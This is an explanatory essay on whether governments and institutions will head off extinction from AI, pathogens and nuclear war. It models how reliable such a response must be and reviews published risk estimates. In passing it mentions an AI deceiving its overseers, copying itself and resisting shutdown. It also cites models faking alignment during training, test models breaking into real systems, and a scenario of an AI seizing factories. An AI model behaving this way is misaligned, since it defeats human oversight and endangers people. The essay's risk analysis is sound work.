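# Will governments and other institutions prevent extinction from advanced technology?

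## The argument that others will act

Extinction risk is the probability that an event kills all humans, or so many that humanity cannot recover. An existential catastrophe is extinction or some other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity (several forecasting studies draw the line at 10%), but the survivors can recover and learn from it. Humanity's good record of recovering from disasters is less reassuring than it looks, because an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to apply its lessons.

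Discussions of extinction from technology usually concern nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. A large nuclear war could kill people directly and then starve many more, if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that someone has altered or built, possibly to spread more easily or kill more often than natural ones. The main worry about advanced AI is loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a system autonomous enough to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down.

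Estimates of AI risk do not always refer to the same event. *Can AI cause human extinction* (Basir, 2026) lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. It also lists an estimate of about 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, but his is for "extreme negative impacts", which may or may not include extinction.

Plenty of people accept that such things could happen in principle and still set the danger aside. Their reason has little to do with the technology. They expect governments, international bodies, companies, scientists or the public (*intervening actors*, for short) to step in first, with research, rules, treaties, pauses or defences. All of that together is the *response*. Spelled out, the argument runs:

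1. The danger will become visible before it is too late to act.
2. The actors with the power to stop it will want to survive.
3. They will be able to stop it.
4. So the probability of extinction is negligible.

Nearly everyone grants premise 2, and its plausibility can make the other two seem plausible too. But a government can want to survive and fail to see the danger, or see it and fail to agree with a rival about who should stop first. It can also want to survive but not want to pay for a particular precaution this year. All three premises have to hold in the same case, and line 4 is a statement about probability. Weakening a premise from "will" to "will usually" also weakens the conclusion.

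### Strong and weak versions

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, argued that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." He called this the Law of Slow-Moving Disasters, according to *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"*, which draws on a fifteen-minute phone interview with him. His usual examples were the famine that Thomas Malthus expected from population growth, global nuclear war, the end of oil, and American government debt. In the interview, he applied the rule to the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. He thought the Singularity was very probable and would likely turn out all right.

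The rule assumes premise 1 instead of supporting it. If a disaster gives little notice, Adams has told us nothing about it.

It is also unclear what counts as "fixed". Readers of the review replied with examples of disasters they thought nobody fixed in time, including Hitler, tobacco, overfishing and the African slave trade. Another reader asked whether Hitler was fixed "in time", since he killed so many people but was stopped before he could kill the many more he wanted to. A third proposed, as a minimal test, that a problem is not fixed if it is still getting worse, and pointed out that annual deaths from smoking were still rising some six decades after researchers had established that it was deadly.

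A campaign that reduces smoking deaths after sixty years has still achieved something, but extinction has to be prevented before it happens. So even if Adams is right that people deal with most problems eventually, that isn't enough for premise 3, which needs them to act in time.

A report on slow threats from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, takes almost the opposite view to Adams's rule. According to the report, even when slow problems get our attention, they "seldom galvanize people to action", because human brains did not evolve to notice and respond to large, slow-moving threats. Institutions exist partly to make up for the limits of human psychology, but someone who starts from Adams's rule still has to explain why slowness should help more than it hurts.

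Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, has given a more careful version of this argument. In June 2025 the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him for his *p(doom)*, slang for the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilisation. Fridman put his own at about 10%, and Pichai gave no number. In the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he says that a leader who aligns the incentives inside an organisation can achieve pretty much anything, "but it's very tough to organize all of humanity that way." He then argues that if p(doom) is actually high, "at some point" everyone will be "aligned in making sure that's not the case", which gives the risk "a self-modulating aspect". He ends by saying that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" but that he has "a lot of faith in humanity kind of rising up to meet that moment."

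Pichai's exact words matter because other versions differ. PPC Land (2025) introduced the interview as a case for "humanity's natural tendency to coordinate in the face of threats", although Pichai began by saying how hard it is to organise humanity. The podcast's own transcript also prints one sentence in two ways. In the highlight at the top, Pichai's optimism "doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which reads almost like a denial. In the body, he plainly admits that he thinks the risk is pretty high, and PPC Land quotes that version.

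Pichai is describing a feedback loop in which greater danger prompts greater effort against it. But people respond to the danger they perceive, while his sentence is about danger that is "actually" there, and a risk can be high without anyone being able to tell. Fridman's reply supplied the missing condition, perhaps unintentionally, when he said that humans come together "as the threat becomes more concrete and real". Pichai also says only that this happens "at some point", which may not be early enough. Using the loop as reassurance can also weaken it. People who count on others to be alarmed have less reason to be alarmed themselves, so if enough people reason this way, fewer will be alarmed.

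Lila Ibrahim, a colleague of Pichai's and chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is less sure than he is that people will see the right danger coming. She told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing extinction is not zero. As Basir reports the interview, she also warned that the catastrophes that happen may not be the ones people predicted, and gave the pandemic as an example of the world failing to anticipate and prepare. Her warning doesn't measure the risk, but it is a problem for premise 1, because a society can watch one danger closely and miss another.

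Weaker versions of the argument are easier to believe. The investor who writes the Aleph Blog holds that total collapse rarely happens because people act individually, through companies and "through their governments (which want to stay in power)". This is premise 2 with "rarely" in place of Adams's "any", and the investor gives the fall of the Soviet Union after Chernobyl as an exception. The economics writer Noah Smith makes a still weaker claim in a passage quoted by The Dispatch. He criticises the environmental forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s for extending exponential curves as though nobody would react. Countermeasures and adaptation slow such a trend, he writes, "sometimes, though not always, slowing it enough to avoid catastrophe entirely."

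Smith seems right, but his argument is a reason to distrust naive extrapolation and doesn't show that any particular danger is small. "Sometimes, though not always" may be good enough for dangers people can recover from, but the exceptions matter much more when a single failure is permanent.

### Three conclusions

Suppose the argument is at least partly right. People draw several different conclusions from it, often in one breath:

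- (a) The probability of extinction is negligible.
- (b) The risk is real, but it should not decide what we do.
- (c) The risk matters, but one more person's or agency's effort adds little.

A small town with a good fire brigade illustrates the difference between the three claims. "Houses here almost never burn down" is like (a). "Don't choose your house by its fire risk" is like (b), and could be sound advice even in a town with a fair number of fires, if insurance is cheap and everyone gets out alive. "The brigade doesn't need another volunteer" is like (c), and knowing how many houses burn each year isn't enough to tell whether it's true.

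Conclusion (a) is a claim about the world. The relevant evidence concerns how likely the catastrophe would be if people did nothing more, and how often responses to dangers of this kind succeed. This includes evidence about whether warnings come early and whether rivals have managed to restrain themselves together. General stories about human ingenuity matter only to the extent that they change the answers to questions like these.

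Answering (b) takes more than facts about the response. It also requires knowing what a precaution costs and what people would give up for it, and a view about how much weight a small chance of an enormous loss deserves. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about (b). The answer also depends on who is choosing. An investor can sensibly ignore extinction, whatever its probability, because no portfolio pays out afterwards, but that reason doesn't apply to a government deciding whether to license a dangerous experiment.

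Assessing (c) requires different evidence about who already works on the problem, how much money and staff they have, what they leave undone, and whether a newcomer's effort adds to theirs or merely replaces it. The overall reliability of the response is a poor guide to whether more effort would help. A response can be reliable because many people each do a little, as with vaccination, and then "others will handle it" is true only while most people don't use it as a reason to do nothing. Extra effort can also be useless when the response is unreliable, if nobody has found anything that works.

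Adams's rule is a good test of the difference. The reviewer who reported it drew a lesson opposite to (c), even though the rule sounds like support for (c). To the extent that Adams is right, the reviewer wrote, "we will owe much to Eliezer and associates" for their loud early warnings. (Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI.) If disasters get fixed because people have advance notice, somebody has to give that notice, and the rule makes that person's work look valuable. The rule might support (c) once everyone has heard the warnings.

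Pichai does not conclude (b) or (c) either. In the same answer, he said that AI is a technology where "you have to actively think about the risks and work very, very hard" to make it turn out well. His optimism about the outcome seems to include the expectation that people will do that work.

### What a judge of the argument has to settle

Three definitions make it easier to say where these people disagree. The *risk without a response*, or *h*, is the probability of catastrophe if existing measures, such as treaties and safety rules, stayed in place but nobody did anything further. The *reliability of the response*, or *q*, is the probability that the response prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The *remaining risk* is the probability that a catastrophe is on its way and the response fails to stop it.

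The definition of *q* covers only dangers that would have led to disaster if no one had acted. A danger that would have passed anyway is no evidence about *q*, however hard people worked on it, so we can't measure reliability just by counting disasters that never happened.

In these terms, Pichai thinks *h* is high and hopes *q* is high too. Adams holds that *q* is practically 1 if there is plenty of notice. Smith claims only that *q* is generally above zero, which is compatible with almost any remaining risk.

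This raises the questions below. The first two are about numbers and what they already include, and the next four test the premises. The choice between (a), (b) and (c) has to come last.

1. How reliable would the response have to be for the remaining risk to count as negligible? This is a short calculation with *h* and *q*.
2. Does a given estimate of the risk already count the response? If so, discounting it again for the response counts the same thing twice. If not, the estimate may be too high as a forecast, which is where Stefan Schubert's "sleepwalk bias" comes in, his name for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster.
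3. Do governments, firms and voters have reason to act, and not just reason to want to survive?
4. Can many of them act together, when each might prefer that another went first?
5. How have people dealt with past dangers, and how much of the success was luck?
6. Will a warning come in time, and will the people with power believe it?
7. What do the answers come to in particular cases? Two that repay the effort are advanced AI and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.
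8. Given whatever risk remains, what should someone with a decision to make do about it?

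## Calculating how reliable the response must be

The remaining risk is the risk without a response, *h*, multiplied by the probability that the response fails, 1 − *q*:

remaining risk = *h*(1 − *q*)

The percentages below are invented to show how the parts fit together, and are not estimates of any real danger.

Take a danger with *h* = 10%. A response that works nine times in ten sounds dependable, but it leaves a remaining risk of 1%. Suppose "negligible" means 1 in 10,000 (where to draw that line is a separate question). Then 1 − *q* can be at most 0.1%, so *q* has to be 99.9%. The required reliability changes a great deal with *h*:

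| Risk without a response (*h*) | *q* needed to leave 1 in 1,000 | *q* needed to leave 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | no response needed | 90% |

Two people can therefore trust governments equally and still disagree about the remaining risk, because one of them thinks the underlying risk is small. Anyone who agrees with Pichai that the underlying risk of AI is "pretty high" is in the upper rows, and can reach conclusion (a), that the probability of extinction is negligible, only if the response is nearly perfect.

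Nobody could establish a *q* of 99.9% by counting successes. Being 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent successes with no failures, and humanity has faced far fewer than 3,000 dangers that would otherwise have ended it. The confidence has to come from examining how each part of the response works.

### Chains and parallel chances

Somebody has to notice the danger, people with power have to believe it is real, they have to act in time, and the measure they choose has to work. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded, then *q* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%, and with *h* at 10% the remaining risk is 3.4%. For *q* to reach 99.9% with four equally reliable steps, each step could fail only about once in 4,000 attempts. Nearly everyone agrees that people want to survive, and that wish makes them more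 likely to act in time, but it doesn't help anyone notice the danger.

Now suppose there are five independent chances to stop the danger, each works half the time, and any one of them is enough. All five fail with probability 1 in 32, so *q* is 97%, much higher than with four fairly reliable steps that must all work. With ten chances instead of five, *q* would be 99.9%.

A step is a link in a chain if its failure leads to catastrophe whatever anyone else does, and one of several parallel chances if someone else can still prevent the catastrophe. There are parallel chances to stop an engineered pathogen. A company that makes DNA to order might refuse the order. If it doesn't, a colleague might report the project, and if nobody does, a quarantine might still contain the outbreak. A vaccine is more like a chain, since people have to identify the disease, design the vaccine, manufacture it and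 deliver it.

It also helps to list what has to happen for the catastrophe to occur. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe one sequence in which harmful effects begin and spread widely, intervention fails, and recovery fails too. Stopping any one necessary step prevents the catastrophe, so a sequence with more necessary steps gives institutions more chances to prevent it. But they warn that some steps may occur together, that a process may start at a later stage, and that we can't tell how much blocking one route reduces the total risk until we've checked the alternatives. For instance, an export check on dangerous equipment can't stop people who can build the equipment at home.

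Most real responses are a mixture. Suppose two governments could each stop a danger alone, and each has the four-step chain from above. If the chains are completely separate, *q* is 88%. If both governments rely on the same scientists to notice the danger, *q* falls to 83%. Adding more governments would raise *q* a little, but never above 90%, because a response can't be more reliable than a step that everyone shares, and the scientists miss the danger 10% of the time.

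Long chains can mislead, though. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%, so someone can make the response look hopeless by adding steps. In the other direction, a list of ten things that must all go wrong before humanity dies out will make *h* look tiny. Forecasters call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the inputs are, but people often include a step that isn't necessary, or estimate each step without taking into account that the earlier ones have already happened.

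The second mistake is to treat the steps as independent. A government that has already noticed a strange new danger and believed the scientists is probably more alert than average, and so more likely to act. In the extreme case, a single weakness, such as a paralysed government, would explain every failure. The four steps would then fail together 10% of the time, and *q* would be 90% instead of 66%. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, writes the probability of an accident at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, as a product of this kind. He adds that dependent events and feedback between systems can make a simple product inadequate.

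Dependence makes a set of parallel chances less reliable, though it makes a chain more reliable. If five coin flips always come up the same way, they are no better than one flip, and *q* drops from 97% to 50%.

### Why an average hides the worst part

So far *q* has been a single number for the whole danger, but it may be very high for some forms of the danger and very low for others.

Suppose 90% of the original risk comes from forms that people can see coming, and the response stops 99% of that risk. The other 10% comes from hidden forms, and the response stops only 20% of it. The average *q* is then about 91%. Of the original risk, 8.9% remains: 0.9% from visible forms and 8% from hidden ones. Hidden forms therefore account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

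Perfecting the response to the visible part would still leave 8%, and would do slightly less good than raising *q* for the hidden part from 20% to only 30%. Yet someone judging the response by the dangers they know about would see a success rate of 99% and might reasonably feel reassured. Lila Ibrahim's worry that the catastrophes that happen may not be the ones people predicted is about the hidden part.

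*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes two kinds of hidden danger. An *unseen risk* is harm that a small group could set off without realising it, most plausibly with a new technology. A *latent risk* comes from an activity that many people take part in without knowing about the damage, as happened with asbestos and, for many decades, with burning fossil fuels.

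People can also know about a danger and misjudge its size. In September 2008, an electrical fault during tests at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Engineers had already analysed helium leaks, but according to Sakharov the flow was well above that in the worst accident their risk analysis had treated as credible. CERN then changed its protective measures. An estimate of how well the old measures worked would have left out the accident that happened if it was based on the accidents in that analysis.

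It's best to do this sort of splitting on paper, because listing the parts of a risk can make the whole feel smaller. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, describe a bias that Karmarkar and Kupor found in 13 experiments. People who learn the separate routes to a bad outcome, with a probability for each, underestimate the total. If you hear that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection, and then that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea and 8% from another, infection will seem less likely than if you had heard only the 58%. A list of ways a technology could kill everyone may have the same effect, so the probabilities need adding up.

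### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide humanity's protection into three layers. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting. *Response*, in their narrower sense, stops a catastrophe that has started from becoming global. *Resilience* lets some people survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. If terrorists planned to release an engineered virus, for example, police might stop them, a quarantine might contain the outbreak, or an isolated community might outlast the pandemic.

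Extinction requires all three layers to fail. The probability is therefore

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. Each of the last two assumes that the previous layer has failed. This makes the product legitimate even if the layers depend on each other, provided that whoever estimates *g* and *e* really does imagine a world in which the earlier defences have just collapsed.

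Some of this protection would exist even if nobody did anything further. Submarine crews and isolated peoples already live out of reach of many disasters, so their chance of surviving belongs in *h*. Only new measures, such as building more refuges, belong in *q*.

The formula can also help divide a budget. Suppose *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, so *p* is 1%. Cutting *c* by ten percentage points halves the risk to 0.5%, while cutting *g* by ten points only lowers it to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing relative changes, by asking which of the three probabilities can be halved the most times with the money available.

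When a layer of defence is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure is often hard. Damage from a large asteroid impact would almost certainly be global, so money would go mainly to finding and deflecting asteroids and to securing food supplies, with little spent on keeping the damage from spreading. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, the cheap improvements to one layer run out and spending on another becomes more worthwhile. A large budget ends up spread over all three layers, though a small one may run out before it reaches them all.

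This advice seems right if the only aim is to make extinction less likely. Someone who also cares about disasters that humanity would survive has an extra reason to favour prevention, because it stops those too.

### When the layers fail together

Suppose the earlier danger with *h* = 10% now faces three new layers of defence, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together only 0.1% of the time. That makes *q* 99.9% and the remaining risk 1 in 10,000, even though each new layer is only 90% reliable.

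If one event, perhaps a major war, has a 5% chance of disabling all three layers at once, and the layers otherwise fail independently as before, the probability that all three fail is 5% plus 95% of 0.1%, or about 5.1%. The remaining risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 200. Halving the failure rate of every layer would barely change this, because nearly all of the 5.1% comes from that one event. Engineers call the failure of several layers from a single cause a *common-cause failure*.

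Dung and Mai (2025) describe the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten will fail together once in ten cases, and nine of them add no protection.

Real systems are closer to the bad case than one might hope. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, has concluded from operating experience and risk assessments that, in general, common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. This is true even though people have spent decades looking for this problem in nuclear plants.

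Incidents in 2026 showed that four AI companies should not always be counted as four independent safeguards. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into real computer systems during security tests, all involving one testing company, Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson called the incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by September, Irregular had connected Google to the same issue. The incidents were nowhere near a catastrophe.

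Alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven of these techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the easiest techniques to adopt shared almost all of their weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer; in another, an AI does the rating; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if a model only pretended to share its developers' aims during training, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it.

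Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reached these results by reasoning about the techniques and didn't measure how often the techniques would fail together. The analysis still supports their advice to researchers that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different conditions.

One event can weaken several layers of defence without looking like a threat to humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example. A terrorist attack at one airport sent extra planes to another, where congestion made it impossible to keep separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two planes collided on the runway. The researchers suggest that even wars that stay regional could similarly weaken the defences against extinction by damaging international cooperation. One way to find such causes is to ask what every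 layer depends on, such as electricity, communications and the attention of the same few officials. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody should store a plan for dealing with a power cut only on a computer.

### Dangers that return

All these calculations assume that people face the danger only once. But many technologies stay dangerous after people first contain them, and people have to do so again in the next crisis or when a more powerful version appears.

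Suppose a danger returns 50 times, would cause a catastrophe each time if nobody responded, and has a 99% chance of being contained each time. The probability of containing it all 50 times is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Raising that probability to 99.9% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000 per occasion.

Intuition is also unreliable here. *Narrative visualizations* (2025) draws on earlier research suggesting that people, on average, underestimate accumulating risks. This average may combine one group that severely underestimates them with another that slightly overestimates them.

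Reducing the number of occasions helps a lot. If the danger returned 10 times instead of 50, the chance of containing it every time would be 90%. Learning helps even more. If the failure rate started at 1% and halved after each success, the chance of containing the danger on all 50 occasions would be about 98%. But the lessons would have to come from near misses and smaller accidents.

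## Finding out whether a risk estimate already counts the response

Calculating the remaining risk means starting from *h*, the risk if nobody did anything further, but people who publish estimates rarely say whether they mean *h*. If someone gives a figure of 10% by 2100, a reader who expects governments to prevent most of that risk should reduce the figure only if it doesn't already include their response.

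Suppose a forecaster thinks *h* is 20% and gives people an even chance of preventing the catastrophe, so she publishes 10%. A reader agrees with her about *h* but thinks *q* is 75%. His own estimate should be a quarter of 20%, or 5%. If he instead takes a quarter of her published 10%, he gets 2.5%, which counts the response twice because her figure already allowed for it.

To adjust a published figure correctly, multiply it by

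(1 − your *q*) / (1 − the forecaster's *q*)

In the example, this is 25% divided by 50%, which halves the figure. If the forecaster assumed no response, the divisor is 1 and the reader can apply the full discount. If the reader and the forecaster agree about *q*, the reader has no reason to lower the figure, however much they both trust governments.

The opposite mistake is to repeat a figure for *h* as a prediction, which makes the danger sound larger than the person who gave the figure believes it is.

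### Warnings that sound like forecasts

A *warning* describes what will happen unless people act, while a *forecast* takes their likely actions into account. A warning therefore gives *h*, and a forecast gives *h*(1 − *q*).

Stefan Schubert based his idea of sleepwalk bias on this distinction in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argues that people too often predict that others will sleepwalk into a disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and scarce resources, and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because many stored years as two digits. Schubert thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

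He suggests two main causes. The first is that it's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will act to stop it. The second is that people switch between warnings and forecasts, often without noticing. Someone who says the oil will run out may mean only that it will run out unless we find more. If we treat that warning as a forecast, it looks too gloomy.

A forecaster with sleepwalk bias may have *h* right but has set *q* too low. The correction above fixes this by raising *q*. A forecaster who already has *q* right doesn't have this bias, and lowering her risk estimate to correct for it would count the response twice.

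Schubert calls the bias a reason to be somewhat less worried about existential risk, other things being equal. People who study existential risk may share the bias, but they have thought about these questions a lot and may have overcome it, or even overcorrected. In a reply to a comment, he allowed that stronger considerations on the other side might make us too optimistic overall.

Readers of the post gave examples of disasters that people failed to prevent despite having time to respond. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, but diplomats still failed to resolve it. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many of its lifeboats left with empty places. Schubert asked whether these were cases of sleepwalking or cases where people had wrongly predicted that somebody would act. That seems a fair question, because his claim is about how often people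 expect sleepwalking compared with how often it happens.

But his own examples have trouble meeting the same standard. One reader pointed out that nobody can tell whether the bias exists without a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which would be difficult to collect. The reader offered climate change as a disaster that happened despite warnings, and someone else immediately disputed that it had happened. Another questioned how many of the disasters on such lists were ever going to happen. A commenter also noted that Malthus had predicted famine *if* the population grew without limit, and had said this didn't have to happen, which would make one of the best-known failed forecasts in history a warning.

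Schubert's examples show that people sometimes leave out the response, but they can't tell us how often. He later added a list of conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it. He gives the financial crisis as an example, and possibly AI with human-level general abilities.
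- People can see the danger, but it isn't vivid enough, especially to voters, to outweigh more immediate concerns. Climate change is his example.
- Conflict gets in the way, as in 1914, or each party leaves the work to others.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert guesses that people don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that don't. If so, their predictions of sleepwalking vary less between dangers than actual sleepwalking does, and applying the same reduction to every forecast won't correct them. A forecast of disaster from Y2K may need a large reduction, because the deadline was known and programmers could fix the fault. A forecast about a fast, invisible danger that rival states would have to tackle together may need none, or may even be too low. He concludes that people should model the response separately for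 each risk.

### When an estimate changes the outcome

Schubert also noticed that a warning can be a poor way to get people to act. "There will be a disaster if nobody does anything" isn't very alarming when everyone knows somebody will act. A prediction that already counts the response, such as "There will probably be a disaster", is much more alarming, and the alarm may lead to enough extra effort to make the prediction false. Such a prediction is *self-defeating*. Schubert suggests this may be why people predict disasters instead of just warning about them.

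*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* applies the idea to climate scientists, who often sound more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. According to the essay, they worry that forecasts that account for society's adaptation would calm the fears driving it. This is a guess about their motives, but if it's right, figures from a scientist's newspaper interview and from the same scientist's paper may need different corrections.

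Optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, and Schubert thinks it would be dangerous to treat sleepwalk bias as a reason for doing less. The same problem arises for Pichai's hope that the risk from AI is "self-modulating" because a high risk will bring everyone together. A small model illustrates how far this feedback could reduce the risk. Its formula and numbers are invented.

Suppose the reliability of the response depends on how large people believe the remaining risk to be. If they believe it is *p*, then

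*q* = *p*/(*p* + *c*)

Here *c* is the level of perceived risk at which the response works half the time. Let *c* be 5%. People who put the risk at 5% then make enough effort for a *q* of 50%, and people who put it at 45% make enough for a *q* of 90%. If *h* is 50%, the results are as follows:

| What people believe the risk is | Reliability of the response (*q*) | What the risk then is |
|---|---|---|
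| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 17% | 42% |
| 13.5% | 73% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 91% | 4.5% |

People who believe there is no risk do nothing and face the full 50%, while a belief that the risk is 50% makes them work so hard that it falls to 4.5%. The only belief that is correct once everyone has acted on it is 13.5%. This value comes from substituting the formula for *q* into *p* = *h*(1 − *q*), which gives *p*² + *cp* = *hc*, and solving for *p*.

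*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a paradox in which some predictions can't be accurate because making them changes the outcome. A reader replied that a quantity such as a probability normally has a *fixed point*, a number that stays true after someone announces it. A fixed point must exist if the outcome changes smoothly with the announcement, but it may not exist if the forecaster has to name a winner or if someone sets out to prove the forecast wrong. In the model the fixed point is 13.5%, so an honest forecaster could publish that figure and be right.

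Pichai's loop does reduce the risk, from 50% to 13.5%, and the proportional reduction is larger when the underlying danger is greater. With *h* at 10% the remaining risk settles at 5%, and with *h* at 100% it settles at 20%, so a tenfold increase in the underlying danger only quadruples the remaining risk. But the risk doesn't go to zero, because people make less effort as they become less afraid. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 with *h* at 50% would require people to be so easily alarmed that a perceived risk of about 1 in 500,000 was enough to make the response work half the time.

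The model optimistically assumes that people see the risk accurately. If they perceive only a tenth of it, the remaining risk settles at 31%. The model also assumes that effort adjusts at once. If each year's effort instead depended on the previous year's risk, and people started out believing the risk was 50%, the risk would be 4.5% in the first year, 26% in the second, 8% in the third and 19% in the fourth. People would make less effort after each low-risk year, which would raise the risk again, but the swings would shrink as the risk approached 13.5%.

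Institutions can break this pattern if they keep up the effort however worried people currently are. Suppose a frightened public sets up an inspectorate with a permanent budget and legal powers, and *q* stays at the 91% it reached when people believed the risk was 50%. The remaining risk then stays at 4.5% even after the public stops worrying. That is a third of the risk that remains with the loop alone, but still far from negligible. So it matters a good deal whether "people will respond" means that they will be worried at the time or that they will have created an institution that keeps working after the worry fades.

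A different curve would give different numbers, and real responses may come in jumps, with nothing happening until a disaster. But whatever the exact curve, people can't hold a real danger at zero if they stop making an effort when they stop being afraid.

### What Toby Ord's 1 in 6 includes

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by AI that doesn't share human aims. People often quote the 1 in 6 as if Ord had assumed that humanity wouldn't respond to the risks.

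Ord's estimate is a forecast. He says in the book that he allowed for humanity taking these risks more seriously as they grow, and that his figures would be substantially higher if concern and spending stayed at their current levels. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us to remove before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, the comparison makes *h* about 1 in 3 and *q* about 50%.

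Someone who trusts institutions more than Ord does, and puts *q* at 90%, should therefore start from 1 in 3 and arrive at 1 in 30. Starting from 1 in 6 would give 1 in 60, which counts the response twice. Ord's comparison with a revolver is too rough to distinguish 1 in 30 from 1 in 40, but it does show that his 1 in 6 already includes the response. Few people who publish estimates explain this much about them.

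### The 2022 forecasting tournament

To find out whether a group of forecasters counted the response, one has to read the reasons they wrote down. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 experts on various risks and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mainly about politics and economics over short periods. The participants argued in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages.

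Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and the median AI expert gave 12%.

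Judging by the teams' written rationales, many participants almost certainly counted the response in their estimates. Some expected laws and technical guardrails to limit the risk as AI matured. One team said its optimists expected regulation and control to develop if AI became a risk, while its pessimists did not think regulation was possible. A team also argued that if an AI tried to take over mines, factories and chip supplies, the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India and others would try to stop it, and that a forecast has to include those attempts. Another team noted a tendency, similar to Schubert's sleepwalk bias, to underestimate defence in uncertain situations like this one.

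So the 0.38% already includes a good deal of trust in governments and armies, and reducing it again on those grounds would count that trust twice. But the rationales summarise the views of whole teams and don't put a number on each argument, so we can't work out from them what *h* or *q* the superforecasters had in mind. A low estimate may also have little to do with the response. Among superforecasters who answered a later survey, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, so the original estimate was low partly because they doubted that the technology would exist in time.

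When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Their forecasts were low, but they evidently didn't conclude that more effort was pointless.

Nobody can check these forecasts about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded people for guessing what the other forecasters would say. Those who guessed best tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar warns that little evidence links this skill to accuracy over long periods, and that the superforecasters' advantage came from guessing one another's views.

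### Two groups that could not agree

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people to find out why estimates of AI risk differ so much. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters from the tournament, and half were specialists concerned about AI. They read each other's arguments, held video calls and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a worldwide tyranny would not have counted.

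Could trust in the response explain a gap that wide? Suppose both groups agreed on an *h* of 20% and the concerned group expected no response at all. The sceptics would then need a *q* of 99.4%. In fact the concerned group did expect some response, and the two sides disagreed about much else. The institute identified four long-run sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take before AI far exceeds humans in every relevant field
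- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human will remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how adequately society will respond to the danger

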